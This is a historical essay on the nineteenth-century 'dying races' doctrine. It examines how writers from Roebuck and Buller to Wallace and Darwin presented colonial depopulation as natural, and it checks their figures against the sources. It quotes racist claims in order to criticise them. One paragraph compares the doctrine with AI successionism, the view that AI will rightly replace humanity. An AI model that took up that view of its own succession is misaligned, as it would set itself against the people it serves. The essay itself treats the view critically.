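# The dying races doctrine: how colonial extinctions were called natural, and the comparison with AI replacing humanity

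## What the dying races doctrine claimed

The dying races doctrine was the belief that indigenous peoples were bound to die out on contact with European civilisation. Scientists, officials, missionaries, settlers and poets in the British Empire and the United States held it from about 1800 until the 1930s. Australian historians call it doomed race theory. J. A. Roebuck, a radical member of the British parliament, wrote in *The Colonies of England* (1849) that when the European meets "any other type of man, that other type disappears". The book was a practical plan for founding colonies, with proposals for land sales and elected assemblies.

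Roebuck named no place, date or cause for the disappearance of native peoples, and treated contact with colonists as enough to bring it about. He didn't pretend that colonists were innocent. He said that Englishmen overlooked the native peoples of Asia, Africa and America, and that it was hypocrisy to hide this. He considered passing over the "original tribes" necessary if mankind was to get the most enjoyment out of the globe. Most writers were less blunt and attributed the disappearance to nature or Providence, which left nobody to blame.

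### Four claims in one

The doctrine made three claims, and Sir Walter Buller, an authority on New Zealand's birds, made all of them in a speech on the decrease of the Māori. He gave it to the Wellington Philosophical Society in February 1884. *Images of Colonisation*, a 1993 article in the *Turnbull Library Record*, quotes the main passage. Buller said the Māori were "dying out very rapidly". This is the *decline claim*, that the population is falling. He predicted that in twenty-five years there would be "only a remnant left", and that in time the race would give way to a more civilised one. This is the *forecast claim*, that the population will fall until nobody is left. Buller thought this was "one of the inscrutable laws of Nature". This is the *cause claim*, that the cause is nature or progress, not what particular people do.

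Buller then recalled a remark by Dr I. E. Featherston, a Wellington politician, that the colonists' plain duty was to "smooth down their dying pillow", and that history would then have nothing to reproach the colonists with. This is the *verdict claim*, that the outcome is acceptable or good and nobody is to blame for it. Buller dated the remark to 1856. The nearest record that *Images of Colonisation* finds is from an election meeting ten years later, where Featherston spoke of making the race's "dying couch" as comfortable as possible.

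Buller wrote as if each of the four claims implied the next, but it is possible to accept the first and reject the rest, as Te Rangi Hiroa, a Māori doctor also known as Peter Buck, did. In his 1922 lecture to the Auckland Institute, *The Passing of the Maori* (Buck, 1924), he estimated that the population before Europeans came was between 200,000 and 500,000, against about 50,000 in his own day. He attributed this collapse to ordinary causes: the guns that traders brought, epidemics and venereal disease, the misuse of alcohol, and the "unnecessary" wars of the 1840s and 1860s. Christian teaching had ended the wars between tribes, and health officers were checking the epidemics. Buck therefore saw no need for an "implied law" that dark-skinned races die out after meeting civilisation.

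The forecast had also failed. Buller's twenty-five years ended in 1909, and Māori numbers were growing. Dr A. K. Newman had given the verdict in 1882, when he told the Wellington society that the disappearance of the Māori was hardly a matter for regret, since they were dying in a quick and easy way. Buck remarked drily that his people had not availed themselves of the death that Dr Newman prescribed. Buck had the benefit of hindsight, and he granted that the writers of the 1860s to the 1880s were probably justified in their gloom. Someone looking only at the falling population figures of 1870 would have found the forecast harder to reject.

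People combined the claims in other ways too. William Howitt rejected the verdict claim outright in *Colonization and Christianity* (1838), calling the European treatment of native peoples a "system of crime", the largest the world had seen. Belief in extinction also did not determine what a person thought colonists should do. The Polish explorer Paul Strzelecki was sure that Aboriginal Australians would die out, so he saw a duty to make the process less painful by supplying rations and leaving tribal organisation alone. Featherston used the same forecast differently over time. In 1851 he argued that the Māori needed no political rights because they would be extinct before they were fit to use them. In 1855 he urged the colonists to do their utmost to delay the end, and in 1860 he denounced the war against the Māori in Taranaki as "unjust and unholy".

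McGregor (1997), in *Imagined Destinies*, a history of the doctrine in Australia, notes that "extinction" usually meant that nobody of full descent would remain, rather than that a people would leave no descendants. Children of mixed parentage, however many, did not count against the prediction, so colonists could regard a people as vanishing even while it was growing by its own count.

### How decisions became nature

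Settler colonialism is colonial rule in which newcomers come to stay and take the land, rather than mainly to trade or to rule. It involves dispossession, the taking of a people's land and of their power to govern themselves. Dispossession happens through a series of human decisions, such as granting a lease, sending troops or closing a river. Naturalising means presenting the result of such decisions as the work of nature.

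Hokkaido, Japan's northern island, is a clear case in which the colonisers were not European. *The Politics of Colonial Translation* (Hirano 2009) describes how the Japanese government in 1879 banned the night fishing for trout and salmon by which the indigenous Ainu lived. The Ainu asked for a delay. Officials refused, citing their illiteracy and ignorance of law, and Japanese settlers took over the fisheries. According to Hirano, two leading scholars of the next generation, the linguist Kindaichi Kyosuke and the ethnographer Torii Ryuzo, knew how the Ainu had lost their livelihood but still described the outcome as nature or destiny. Torii admired the northern peoples' woodcraft and embroidery but considered the peoples themselves "naturally destined to vanish".

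Writers gave different supposed natural causes. William Hull, a magistrate in Victoria, told a committee of the colony's legislature in 1858 that Providence meant the inferior races to pass away before the superior. A year later, F. D. Fenton proposed that every species has a natural lifespan and that the Māori were near the end of theirs. A third explanation came from Social Darwinism, the use of natural selection to explain or justify some human groups' dominance over others. Hirano finds Social Darwinism spreading in Japan in the 1880s and 1890s.

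The idea of competition between races predates Darwin's *Origin of Species* (1859), although later writers have often labelled the whole idea "social Darwinism". *Images of Colonisation* notes that the German naturalist Ernest Dieffenbach suggested in 1843 that a less vigorous race may die off where another spreads. God, old age and competition are very different causes, yet writers made the same forecast from each. That is some reason to think that the forecast came first and the explanations were found to fit it.

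### Where and when people told it

In *Dark Vanishings*, Patrick Brantlinger (2003) traces the doctrine across the British Empire and North America and places its height between the early 1800s and the First World War. Charles Wentworth Dilke, an English writer who toured the English-speaking countries, predicted in *Greater Britain* (1868) that in twenty years there would "scarcely be one of pure blood alive" among the Indians of Canada and the United States. He also wrote that the Māori had fallen from 200,000 to 20,000 in about thirty years. The 1867 estimate in Buck's table is nearly twice Dilke's 20,000, so even the claim of decline, the most factual of the doctrine's four claims, could rest on poor numbers.

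In Australia, the prediction that Aboriginal people would die out was common by the 1830s. Tasmania became the standard proof because colonists believed that its first people had died out by 1876, which Brantlinger calls a "distressing but convenient myth". Observers also treated Pacific islands, including Hawaii, as evidence that neighbouring peoples would die out. Buck recalled that they expected this of the Māori partly because other Polynesian peoples seemed to be dying out. Russian scholars took the extinction of Siberia's native peoples for granted, and governors-general discussed it in their reports without blaming the authorities. Modern historians doubt that those peoples were dying out.

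The doctrine was hard to apply in southern Africa, because the African majority plainly was not vanishing. Writers there still lamented a dying race, and some expected particular African peoples to disappear. But Theodore Roosevelt, the future American president, complained in his history of the American frontier that the English in South Africa faced a native population that "neither dies out nor recedes". *Constructions of Racial Savagery in Early Twentieth-Century US Narratives of White Civilization* (Aragon 2024) discusses this alongside American writing on race. The statistician Frederick Hoffman predicted in 1896 that Black Americans would slowly die out, but most white writers of the time complained that the Black population was permanent, while describing Native Americans as conveniently disappearing.

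In *Oceana* (1886), the English historian James Anthony Froude explained the difference by claiming that wild peoples, like wild animals, survive only if they accept domestication. He wrote that "the negro" submits and becomes useful, while "the Red Indian and the Maori" pine away as in a cage. Froude meant this as natural history, but it also matches what colonists wanted from each group, which was labour from the first and land from the others. A law of nature would not obviously produce that pattern.

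The main dates run as follows.

| Year | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1784 | United States | Philip Freneau writes "The Dying Indian", an early example of the Indian death song |
| 1825 | Australia | The judge Barron Field puts the coming end of the Aboriginal people into verse |
| 1830 | United States | Congress passes the Indian Removal Act, for which the doctrine, in Brantlinger's view, was the ideological basis |
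| 1837 | New Zealand | James Busby reports that Māori deaths may before long leave the country without one native inhabitant |
| 1871 | Britain | Charles Darwin discusses the extinction of races in *The Descent of Man* |
| 1899 | Hokkaido | Japan passes a "protection" act that tries to turn the Ainu into farmers |
| 1901 | New Zealand | The census shows Māori numbers rising, and many colonists explain the result away |
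| 1913 | United States | Builders break ground in New York for a National American Indian Memorial, which nobody ever completes |
| 1930s | Australia | Anthropologists and officials begin to argue over how Aboriginal people will survive, not only whether |

### The historians of the doctrine

Historians and literary scholars have studied the doctrine separately from the history of the peoples it described. Brantlinger focuses on the figure of the "self-exterminating savage", the negative counterpart of the noble savage. Nineteenth-century writers knew about violence and disease, but many gave more weight to the peoples' own customs, such as warfare, infanticide, nomadism and human sacrifice. This reasoning made settlers at most witnesses to the extinction. Brantlinger calls the tone of these accounts "proleptic elegy", a lament for people who are still alive, which let writers mourn them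 while taking possession of their land.

Brantlinger argues that missionaries, soldiers, scientists and humanitarians all agreed that some or all "primitive" races would disappear. The range of texts supports this well for European and white American authors, though there were dissenters. The explorer and governor George Grey insisted around 1840 that Aboriginal Australians were as capable of civilisation as anybody. Brantlinger also argues that the stereotype helped cause the deaths, because it eased guilt and sometimes encouraged violence. Poems and travel books cannot establish this second claim, which needs evidence from laws, orders and budgets that somebody acted on the belief, or failed to act because of it.

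McGregor argues that white Australians saw Aboriginal extinction as destiny, not just as possible or likely, and thought it would happen whatever anyone did. They did not get this certainty from population figures, since nobody had any for most of the continent. His best evidence is that Watkin Tench and David Collins, officers who arrived with the first British fleet in 1788, did not mention extinction even though they saw smallpox devastate the people around Sydney the following year. Both still held the eighteenth-century view that all peoples can advance from savagery to civilisation. The forecast spread only in later decades, as colonists lost faith that Aboriginal people could become "civilised". On his account, the doctrine arose when ideas of race and progress were combined. He shows that it weakened between the world wars as anthropologists and reformers gradually separated the two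 ideas, though it lingered until at least the 1950s.

Sadiah Qureshi, a historian of science, race and empire, traces the history of extinction as a scientific idea in *Vanished* (2025). Europeans once believed that species were God's perfect, unchanging creations and so could not be lost. In the late eighteenth century, fossils such as mammoth bones persuaded naturalists that whole species had vanished, and extinction soon came to seem common, even inevitable. Europeans and Americans then predicted the end of peoples from the Beothuk of Newfoundland to Aboriginal Australians, and justified persecution by describing extinction as a natural process. Qureshi concludes that extinction is also a political choice.

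Her argument fits the doctrine's claim about cause better than its forecast. No one needed fossils to see that a people might be destroyed. As Brantlinger notes, the Spanish friar Bartolomé de Las Casas was already writing about the destruction of the peoples of the Americas in 1552, long before anyone had identified a mammoth, and he blamed Spaniards. The new science gave writers a way to describe the destruction as if no one had caused it.

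The doctrine can be compared with AI successionism, the view that AI will rightly or inevitably take humanity's place, either as ruler of the future or as the beings that matter in it. Some people who hold that view also attribute the replacement to evolution and say it is no loss. In the colonial case, population counts can test the decline claim and, once enough years have passed, the forecast. Evidence on causes of death and government records can test the cause claim. Population counts can't settle the verdict claim, but the records provide evidence about who was to blame, and the testimony of the peoples concerned provides evidence about whether the outcome was acceptable. Surveys and experiments can show whether people more readily accept an outcome when they think it is natural.

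## Scientific writing on human extinction before Darwin

Every part of the dying races doctrine, including the idea of competition between races, was in print before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. The doctrine drew on fossil research, the theory of population, a theory of how societies develop, and religion. Brantlinger's article on these early theories, *Savage Endings*, uses works by both economists and naturalists.

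### How extinction became ordinary

In 1796 the French anatomist Georges Cuvier compared the teeth and jaws of the mammoth with those of living elephants. He showed that the Indian and African elephants are separate species and that the mammoth differed from both. Until then, people could explain the bones found in Siberia as those of ordinary elephants that had wandered north or drowned in a flood. Cuvier also thought it unlikely that mammoths still lived somewhere unexplored, because travellers would probably have noticed so large an animal. He later described many other extinct species, and within about twenty years most naturalists accepted that species die out.

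Cuvier attributed extinctions to sudden catastrophes in the distant past, which he called revolutions. The Scottish geologist Charles Lyell argued in *Principles of Geology* (1830–33) that the forces now at work on the earth are enough to explain its history, and in the second volume he applied this to living things. He argued that species die out one at a time, now as in the past, because climates shift, coastlines move, and new species arrive and take the food or the space.

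Lyell extended the argument to people. He called the destruction of "savage" tribes by an advancing colony a faint image of what happens when a species meets a stronger rival. He counted the extermination of the American Indians and Aboriginal Australians within a few centuries among the most certain of future events. Yet he thought the races concerned had equal capacities for improvement, so he based his forecast on newcomers taking the land, not on inborn inferiority. Colonists were indeed taking the land, but unlike plants spreading into new territory, they could be forbidden to do so by a parliament.

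Others had already written about lost peoples in the language of geology. The Prussian naturalist Alexander von Humboldt's *Personal Narrative of Travels to the Equinoctial Regions of America* described "fatal revolutions which have swept off whole tribes". Humboldt asked what had become of the first inhabitants of Cuba, Santo Domingo and Jamaica, and of the Guanches of Tenerife, who had left only mummies in caves. Spain had conquered all four islands, so the causes were recent enough to be known. In 1851, the ethnologist R. G. Latham's *Man and His Migrations* listed Lyell's geology among the influences on ethnology.

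### Population, stages and Providence

Thomas Malthus argued in his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that population tends to grow faster than the food supply until war, famine, disease or restraint holds it back. For the enlarged edition of 1803, he collected travellers' accounts of such checks, including infanticide and constant warfare, in Australia, the Pacific and the Americas. Later writers could conclude from these accounts that native peoples were destroying themselves.

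Malthus's theory, however, predicts recovery rather than extinction after a plague, because the survivors have more food each. For the decline to continue, something must keep reducing the food supply, and for people who live by hunting the obvious candidate is the loss of their land. Malthus recognized this and expected American settlers to drive the Indians back until none were left. He doubted that anyone had a moral right to push even a thinly settled people into a corner to starve.

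The theory of stages came from eighteenth-century writers, many of them Scottish, who ranked societies by how they got their living, from hunting through herding and farming to commerce. In its early form, the theory held that any people could advance. Buchan and Burnett (2025), in *Specimens for the "science of man"*, find a tension in Enlightenment thought between this belief in one human species with common aptitudes and a growing conviction that races differed in their capabilities. By the 1840s British ethnologists were sorting races by their progress. Goodall, in *Performing ethnology*, describes their view that some races had advanced quickly, others had moved slowly or stood still, and the "lower" ones had gone backwards. Peoples thought to have stopped advancing seemed to have no place in a world of farms and commerce.

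Colonisation sometimes produced the supposed proof that a people had not progressed. The British parliamentary committee of 1837, discussed below, heard that some North American Indians had once grown enough corn to supply starving settlers. Settlers then drove them back, and the fur trade turned them into wanderers. The Aborigines Protection Society, a London campaigning group founded that year, added that people had little reason to take up farming when they saw that cultivated land was the next to be seized.

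Some writers appealed to Providence as well as nature. In his 1843 book, Dieffenbach suggested that races compete. He also wondered whether Providence meant the Māori to disappear, as *Images of Colonisation* notes, and didn't choose between the two explanations.

### Five texts, 1837 to 1851

Five British accounts from 1837 to 1851 agreed that native populations were falling but disagreed about nearly everything else. James Busby, the British Resident (official representative) in New Zealand, reported on Māori mortality in June 1837. A House of Commons Select Committee reported the same year on the native peoples in and around British colonies. James Cowles Prichard, a Bristol doctor and the leading British ethnologist of his day, gave an address on the extinction of human races in 1839. The anatomist Robert Knox published *The Races of Men* in 1850, and the philosopher Herbert Spencer published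 *Social Statics* in 1851.

| Text | Forecast | Cause | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busby | Extinction before long | Unknown; the visible causes are too weak | None; he asks for British rule |
| Select Committee | Destruction will continue unless Britain changes course | Colonists, traders and government policy | A crime and a waste of money |
| Prichard | Many races will probably go | Contact with colonists, the latest case of an ancient pattern | A calamity, and a loss to science |
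| Knox | Most dark races outside the tropics will go | Race, working through war and the taking of land | Indifference |
| Spencer | Peoples that stay "savage" must give way | Progress | Good in the long run, but colonial governments are still to blame |

Sir Richard Bourke, the governor of New South Wales, sent Busby's report to London with his own despatch, *On British Settlement in New Zealand*. Busby described "district after district" without inhabitants and a population that was already only a remnant of the one some European residents remembered. He doubted that Māori wars had been less bloody before firearms. He accepted that drink, tobacco, venereal disease, the abuse of women on board ships and the killing of the resulting babies all contributed, but thought that together they were "quite inadequate" to explain the decline, because Māori who lived with the missionaries, and so escaped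 both the violence and the vice, were dying too, as were their children.

Busby's argument by elimination failed because it left out ordinary infections, which a missionary family could carry as easily as a ship's crew. He reported that Māori compared their own losses with the large, healthy families of the English and concluded that the English God was making room for the newcomers. Busby did not attribute the deaths to Providence himself, but he thought the belief had made Māori careless of their lives.

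Busby wanted Britain to take New Zealand under its protection and station troops there, and a dying population made his case more urgent. Captain William Hobson, a naval officer whose letter Bourke also enclosed, saw the population falling too but attributed the decline to tribal war. He proposed small British trading enclaves, and only where Māori cheerfully agreed to them. Hobson added that Busby was alone among the British residents in fearing a Māori attack, which is a reason to read Busby's alarm with some caution.

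The Select Committee took a much wider view, going through the evidence colony by colony. Its chairman was Thomas Fowell Buxton, who had led the campaign in parliament against slavery. In Newfoundland, settlers had occupied the native people's hunting and fishing grounds and killed many of them. The committee concluded that "we have exterminated the natives". It said that taking a people's hunting grounds could clear a country as completely as driving them out by force. Some of its numbers were guesses. One traveller supposed that the Cree, who were spread over a vast area, had fallen from at least 8,000 to at most 300 in thirty or forty years.

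William Broughton, the Anglican bishop in Sydney, told the committee that wherever Europeans met Aboriginal people "they appear to wear out", and that those in closest contact would be extinct within a few years. "I will not say exterminated", he added. Unlike "exterminated", "extinct" does not imply that anyone destroyed them. But the committee printed his evidence next to an account of murders by stock-keepers and killings by military parties.

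The committee expected the harm to continue "unless strongly checked", and thought the spread of Christianity, together with respect for native peoples' civil rights, could check it. Its best example came from Upper Canada, where the Chippewa leader Kahkewaquonaby, also called Peter Jones, described a mission village on the River Credit. The people there had owned no houses or fields ten years earlier and now had about forty houses. The committee credited this change to their conversion. The example counts against a law of extinction, but the converts had also asked for oxen, schools and instruction in farming, so it doesn't show how much of the change was due to religion and how much to practical help. The committee also appealed to Britain's self-interest, estimating that one recent frontier war in South Africa had cost the country more than £240,000.

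Prichard was close to this circle. According to Theories of Race, a website on the history of racial thought, he believed that all humans descend from a single pair. His address to the British Association for the Advancement of Science appeared in the *Monthly Chronicle* in December 1839 as *On the Extinction of Human Races*. In it he traced the pattern back to Cain and Abel, when the first farmer killed the first shepherd, and warned that most of the world's aboriginal nations might be gone within another century. Prichard still treated Cain's choice to kill as a crime, but by presenting it as the start of a pattern, he made later killings seem predictable.

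Prichard called for efforts to rescue the threatened peoples and for a record of them before they disappeared. The Association voted £5 to print a list of questions for travellers. Charles Darwin helped to draw up these *Queries respecting the Human Race*, which begin with measurements of the body and head and ask for skulls where travellers could collect them. The *Queries* say that the answers might help colonists see the advantage of "preserving, instead of annihilating" native populations, and they include a question about whether a people's numbers had changed, but travellers could answer all the questions without protecting anyone. Buchan and Burnett argue that instructions of this kind turned people into specimens. In his last set of instructions, published in 1849 after his death, Prichard told naval officers and other travellers to bring home a collection of skulls.

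Knox had no patience with efforts to save threatened peoples. A former army surgeon in southern Africa, he held that "race is everything" and that the "Saxon" peoples of northern Europe would dominate the rest. Anderson and Perrin, in *How race became everything*, trace the mid-century turn towards the belief that races were created separately partly to Australia. Europeans had treated the ability to rise above nature, especially by cultivating the soil, as the mark of being human. When Aboriginal people did not take up farming, some Europeans began to doubt that all humans were of one kind.

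Knox described the conflict between American settlers and the dark races as a war of extermination, and remarked that a "profitable war is a pleasant thing for a Saxon nation". He thought the dark races, like other animals, had only a limited course to run, so it mattered little how they came to an end. Most writers who naturalised extinction left out the killers, but Knox treated their conduct as natural too, arguing that seizing land is what Saxons do. He did not champion empire, however. He mocked officials who professed humanity towards the people they were displacing, and he doubted that Europeans could ever settle permanently in the tropics, which is why he did not expect tropical Africans to vanish.

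Spencer's *Social Statics* comes closest to welcoming the extinctions. He wrote that the forces working towards perfect human happiness take no account of the suffering they cause, and that they clear away peoples who stand in the way just as they clear away beasts of prey. In his view, a people that had remained savage too long had to make room for its superiors. He gave no population figures. He believed that living things change by adapting to their circumstances and passing on what they acquire, not by natural selection. In another chapter he condemned colonial governments for robbing and mistreating native peoples, because this broke his rule that nobody may infringe another person's equal freedom. Spencer therefore accepted only half of the verdict claim, since he approved of the outcome but did not excuse the governments.

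### Blaming the colonists, accepting the forecast

British humanitarians, many of them evangelicals or Quakers who had campaigned against slavery, generally blamed colonists for the deaths, but many still accepted the forecast that Indigenous peoples would die out. Accepting it could weaken their resistance even when their anger was sincere. If a people will die out whatever anyone does, stopping a land sale or hanging a murderer saves nobody for long, and people can only be kind to the survivors and write down their languages.

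The Aborigines Protection Society complained of this in its 1837 preface to a reprint of the Select Committee's report, criticising sympathisers who "seek in a gloomy despondency an excuse for their supineness and neglect". It also called the belief that Heaven had decreed the extinction a libel on God. The Society insisted that the destruction had come about by "no mysterious, and to us inexplicable process" but through the greed and ambition of people who called themselves Christians. Busby had reached nearly the opposite view of the causes in the same year. The Society was trying to recruit supporters, so it had a motive to exaggerate sympathisers' apathy, but it probably wouldn't have argued at such length against a belief that nobody held.

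Fear of extinction could also make dispossession look like rescue. In 1831 an official committee in Van Diemen's Land (now Tasmania) recommended removing its whole Aboriginal population, arguing that this would protect the settlers and prevent "the entire destruction of the Aborigines themselves". The governor, George Arthur, regretted having to drive a "noble-minded race" from its hunting grounds, and described the government as the unwilling and unavoidable instrument of the injury. By September 1834 George Augustus Robinson, who managed the removal, had moved all but four of the people Arthur knew of to Flinders Island, leaving the land to the settlers. Even the Select Committee, which blamed British policy for the crisis, wrote that by then nobody could think of a better course.

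Sir Francis Bond Head, the lieutenant governor of Upper Canada, argued similarly in 1836 that contact with whites was fatal to Indians and that moving them away was the greatest kindness Britain could do them. The people he wanted to move objected, and the Aborigines Protection Society took up their case in its papers of June 1839, so not all humanitarians accepted that removal was kind.

The main reply to the charge of fatalism is that humanitarians won real concessions, sometimes by warning of extinction. Massey University Press's *Extract from Becoming Aotearoa* describes how three Protestant missionary societies lobbied the Colonial Office, the British ministry for the colonies, to keep colonists out of New Zealand, pointing to Tasmania as the nearest example of what would follow. Colonists went anyway, but in 1839 the government told Hobson, the captain who had reported on the country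 two years earlier, to seek sovereignty only with the "free intelligent consent" of the Māori. In southern Africa, the Colonial Office made the Cape government return land it had annexed from the Xhosa in 1835. The Select Committee also recommended that colonial governors take responsibility for protecting Aboriginal people, and Towards Truth's entry on the *Report of the Parliamentary Select Committee on Aboriginal Tribes* notes that New South Wales then put this into its legislation.

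Missionary societies warned that a people would die out unless Britain acted, and used the warning to call for action. Predicting that the people would die out whatever Britain did left little to do except make their last years comfortable. Humanitarians switched between the two predictions, often within one speech, and it was harder to treat extinction as preventable after colonists had taken the land than before they arrived. The concessions were also weak where they depended on officials who had already given up on keeping people in their own country. In 1838, when the government set up a protectorate for Aboriginal people at Port Phillip, in what is now Victoria, it chose Robinson as chief protector.

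## Darwin, Wallace and the evolutionary version

Natural selection gave the dying races doctrine a mechanism its earlier supporters had lacked. Individuals vary, and those best fitted to their surroundings leave more offspring, so their traits spread. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, an English naturalist who had collected specimens in the Amazon and the Malay Archipelago, developed this theory independently. Darwin said almost nothing about humans in *On the Origin of Species*. Wallace was the first to apply the theory to human races, and used it to explain why native peoples were dying in the colonies.

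### Wallace in 1864

Wallace chose to address the Anthropological Society of London, most of whose leading members believed that human races were separate species. The society had debated the extinction of races a few weeks earlier, in January 1864. Richard Lee told that meeting that the Māori were dying out like the Tasmanians. He admitted that disease, drink and fighting did not fully explain the decline, but he welcomed the spread of European civilisation that went with it. Thomas Bendyshe replied that a people need not die out when it meets a stronger one. He pointed to the Philippines, where the native population had survived three centuries of Spanish rule, and argued that peoples disappear where they lose the land that feeds them. Comparing peoples who had lost their land with peoples who had kept it could have tested this claim.

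On 1 March, in *The Origin of Human Races and the Antiquity of Man*, Wallace tried to reconcile the members who counted several human species with those who counted one. He reasoned that an animal with a slight injury or illness soon dies because no other animal feeds it. Humans share food and divide their work, so a weak or slow person can survive. When the climate turns cold they make clothes and build houses, where an animal would need thicker fur. Once early humans lived this way, he argued, selection stopped changing their bodies and acted on their minds. Tribes with more foresight, self-restraint and sympathy outlasted tribes with less. He concluded that the physical differences between races must be extremely old, from a time before people had speech or moral feelings.

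Wallace applied this argument to the colonies by adding a claim about climate. He thought that hard winters had made northern peoples hardier and more provident. He also said that no civilisation native to the tropics was known, though the ruined cities of the Maya were already famous. He concluded that the native peoples of the Americas, Tasmania, Australia and New Zealand were dying from "the inevitable effects of an unequal mental and physical struggle". He wrote that Europeans increased at their expense, just as European weeds were overrunning North America and Australia.

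Wallace gave no population figures and examined no colony. He denied that the deaths had "any one special cause", so no evidence about causes could count against his explanation. A massacre, an epidemic and a famine would all count as part of the struggle. His reasoning about morals was circular. He argued that sympathy and a sense of right help a group to survive, saw that Europeans were surviving, and credited them with better morals. A group with better guns or earlier exposure to smallpox would have won just as surely without better morals.

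One of his footnotes counts against the word "inevitable", because in it he quoted writers who compared New Zealand with Britain at the time of the Roman invasion and placed the early Germans only a few steps above savagery. If those comparisons were sound, peoples at that stage had already survived contact with a far stronger civilisation, and the Europeans he was praising were their descendants.

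Wallace's 1864 paper ended with a forecast that the more intellectual and moral races "must displace the lower and more degraded races". Eventually one race would fill the earth, and its members would be so considerate that they would need no government. Wallace credited Herbert Spencer's *Social Statics* with suggesting the idea. This was the most optimistic form of the verdict claim, since it made extinction a step towards paradise. He later moved away from this view, and in *The Malay Archipelago* (1869) he wrote that most of the English population had advanced no further than "the savage code of morals", and that many had sunk below it. He still believed in natural selection, so the ranking of peoples in his 1864 paper can't have followed from the theory alone.

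### Darwin's forecast and his cases

Darwin marked the paper's sentence on inevitable extinction with a double line in his copy, according to Tony Barta, an Australian historian who wrote about Darwin and genocide in 2005. Darwin made a similar forecast in *The Descent of Man* (1871), writing that within some centuries the civilised races "will almost certainly exterminate, and replace, the savage races throughout the world".

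Darwin made the forecast while answering critics who objected that no living creature fills the gap between apes and humans. He replied that extinction produces such gaps, and that this one would widen once the great apes and the "savage" races were both gone. He used the end of whole peoples as an illustration, and placed Africans and Aboriginal Australians nearer to the gorilla than Europeans were. He gave no evidence for the forecast at that point.

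Darwin gives the evidence in the following chapter, in a section on the extinction of races, which he enlarged for the second edition of 1874. In January of that year Henry Howorth, who had published criticisms of Darwin's views on fertility, wrote to him about the extinction of populations, and Darwin thanked him in the text. The website Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces the whole section.

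Darwin began with the checks that hold down every population, such as famine, sickness, war and the deaths of infants. He argued that if any of these grew even slightly stronger, a tribe would start to shrink, and its neighbours would then destroy or absorb it. He thought that contact with a civilised nation strengthened several checks at once. In his account, farming was fatal to people who "cannot, or will not, change their habits", and newcomers brought diseases and liquor. In many cases, however, he believed the most powerful cause was a fall in fertility, together with sickness among the children, both brought on by changed conditions of life, even where the new conditions were not harmful in themselves.

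His three main cases were Tasmania, New Zealand and Hawaii, which he called the Sandwich Islands.

| Place | Darwin's figures for the native population |
|---|---|
| Tasmania | 7,000 to 20,000 at first colonisation; 120 in 1832; 46 in 1847; 4 in 1864 |
| New Zealand | 53,700 in 1858; 36,359 in 1872 |
| Hawaii | About 300,000 in 1779; 130,313 in 1832; 51,531 in 1872 |

Darwin wrote that fighting soon reduced Tasmania's Aboriginal population, and that the government then moved the last 120 people to Flinders Island. He thought the island healthy and the people well treated, yet they kept dying. When nine women were left, only two had ever had children. Darwin quoted a Dr Story, who said that the people would have reared more children if colonists had left them to roam, and a Mr Davis, who mainly blamed their banishment and the depression that followed. Both men were describing the effects of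 a government decision, but Darwin classed their evidence under "changed conditions", a term broad enough to include both exile and a change in the weather.

The figures for New Zealand came mostly from Fenton, the magistrate mentioned earlier who thought species had a natural lifespan. His population research was better than that idea suggests. Missionaries in the Waikato district had listed the local people by name in 1844, and in 1858 Fenton traced what had become of those in several tribes. The tribes had shrunk from 1,699 people to 1,369, a fall of 19.42 per cent, and the number of adults for each child under fourteen had risen from 2.57 to 3.27. In his reading notes, Darwin singled out the size of the fall, the shortage of children and the infertility of the women.

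Darwin presented the 19.42 per cent as if it described all of New Zealand, although it came from selected tribes in one district. He also used another author's totals for the whole country, which gave a fall of 32.29 per cent between 1858 and 1872. The 1872 total is doubtful because Buck's table gives 45,470 Māori in 1874. The population could not have grown by a quarter in two years, so at least one of the counts must have been badly wrong.

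The decline of the native Hawaiian population was real and terrible, but Darwin's account of it contains errors that simple arithmetic exposes. He put the fall between 1832 and 1872 at 68 per cent, but his own figures give 60. He also reported that the 1872 census found 31,650 males and only 25,247 females, and took this as a sign that too few girls were being born. Those numbers add up to 56,897, over 5,000 more than the native population in his table, so they must include foreigners. If all of those foreigners were men, the ratio among Hawaiians was only about 104 males to 100 females. Darwin was working from second-hand summaries. The Darwin Correspondence Project, which edits his letters, has extracts from a newspaper report on this census that somebody copied for him.

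### Why fertility fell, according to Darwin

Darwin drew his explanation from his work on domestic animals. Many wild animals stop breeding in captivity, even if they are healthy and remain in their own country. Tame elephants rarely bred in India, but they often did in Ava, in Burma, where keepers let the females wander in the forest. Various American monkeys had lived in captive pairs for years without producing young. When captive animals did breed, the offspring were often weak and died early. Domesticated animals, by contrast, could stay fertile through almost any change.

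Darwin then applied this to people. He thought "savages", especially islanders who had long lived in nearly uniform conditions, resembled wild animals, while civilised people were more like domesticated ones because they had moved about, mixed and become used to variety. A sudden change of habits would therefore make the islanders partly sterile and their children sickly, whereas Europeans could go anywhere without these effects. In his view, even a small loss of fertility, added to the usual checks on population growth, would lead to extinction.

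Darwin thought the people of Pitcairn Island, who were descended from English mutineers and Tahitian women, could test whether mixed ancestry protected people against changed conditions. If it did, they should thrive. After they moved to Norfolk Island in 1856, their population grew from 194 to 300 in twelve and a half years. The exiled Tasmanians had fallen from 120 to 46 in fifteen years. But the two groups differed in much more than ancestry. The Pitcairn families had run their own island for decades with no colonists on it, while the Tasmanians had survived a war with settlers and were living in exile under government control.

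Darwin's best parallel for the Tasmanians was captive animals that failed to breed. An elephant that breeds in the forests of Ava but not in an Indian stable doesn't have a defective constitution, and its keepers could restore its fertility by releasing it. The parallel also suggests that the people in charge of the Tasmanians could have changed the result.

Fenton's report also contains evidence against Darwin's theory. The village of Rangiaowhia, in the Waikato, had taken up wheat before its neighbours, had adopted European clothes and habits most fully, and had more European residents than the rest of the district combined. If changed habits cause sterility, its population should have been shrinking fastest, but it had fallen by 13.10 per cent, against 19.42 per cent in the tribes as a whole. Fenton drew attention to this more than once, but Darwin did not mention it.

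He also left out Fenton's comparison of child deaths. About one child in 34 died each year in the villages, compared with one in 81 at a mission school near Rangiaowhia, where the children ate wheat and drank milk. Fenton calculated that at the school's rate, 82 of the 475 children on the 1844 list would have died by 1858, but 192 had. The school averaged only 54 pupils, and the figures excluded those who stayed less than six months, so the comparison may overstate the difference. Still, it suggested that the causes included food and housing, which a government could improve. Fenton wanted secure legal title to Māori land, partly so that families would keep cows and have milk for their children. His scheme would also have brought in European settlers as buyers.

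Introduced disease offered a medical alternative to Darwin's theory. Fenton had dismissed it as a main cause, partly because one of his informants had never heard of a fatal case of syphilis among Māori. But a disease can prevent births without killing anybody. Buck, a doctor, later wrote that venereal disease had worked "havoc on the fertility of the race" before the disease died out.

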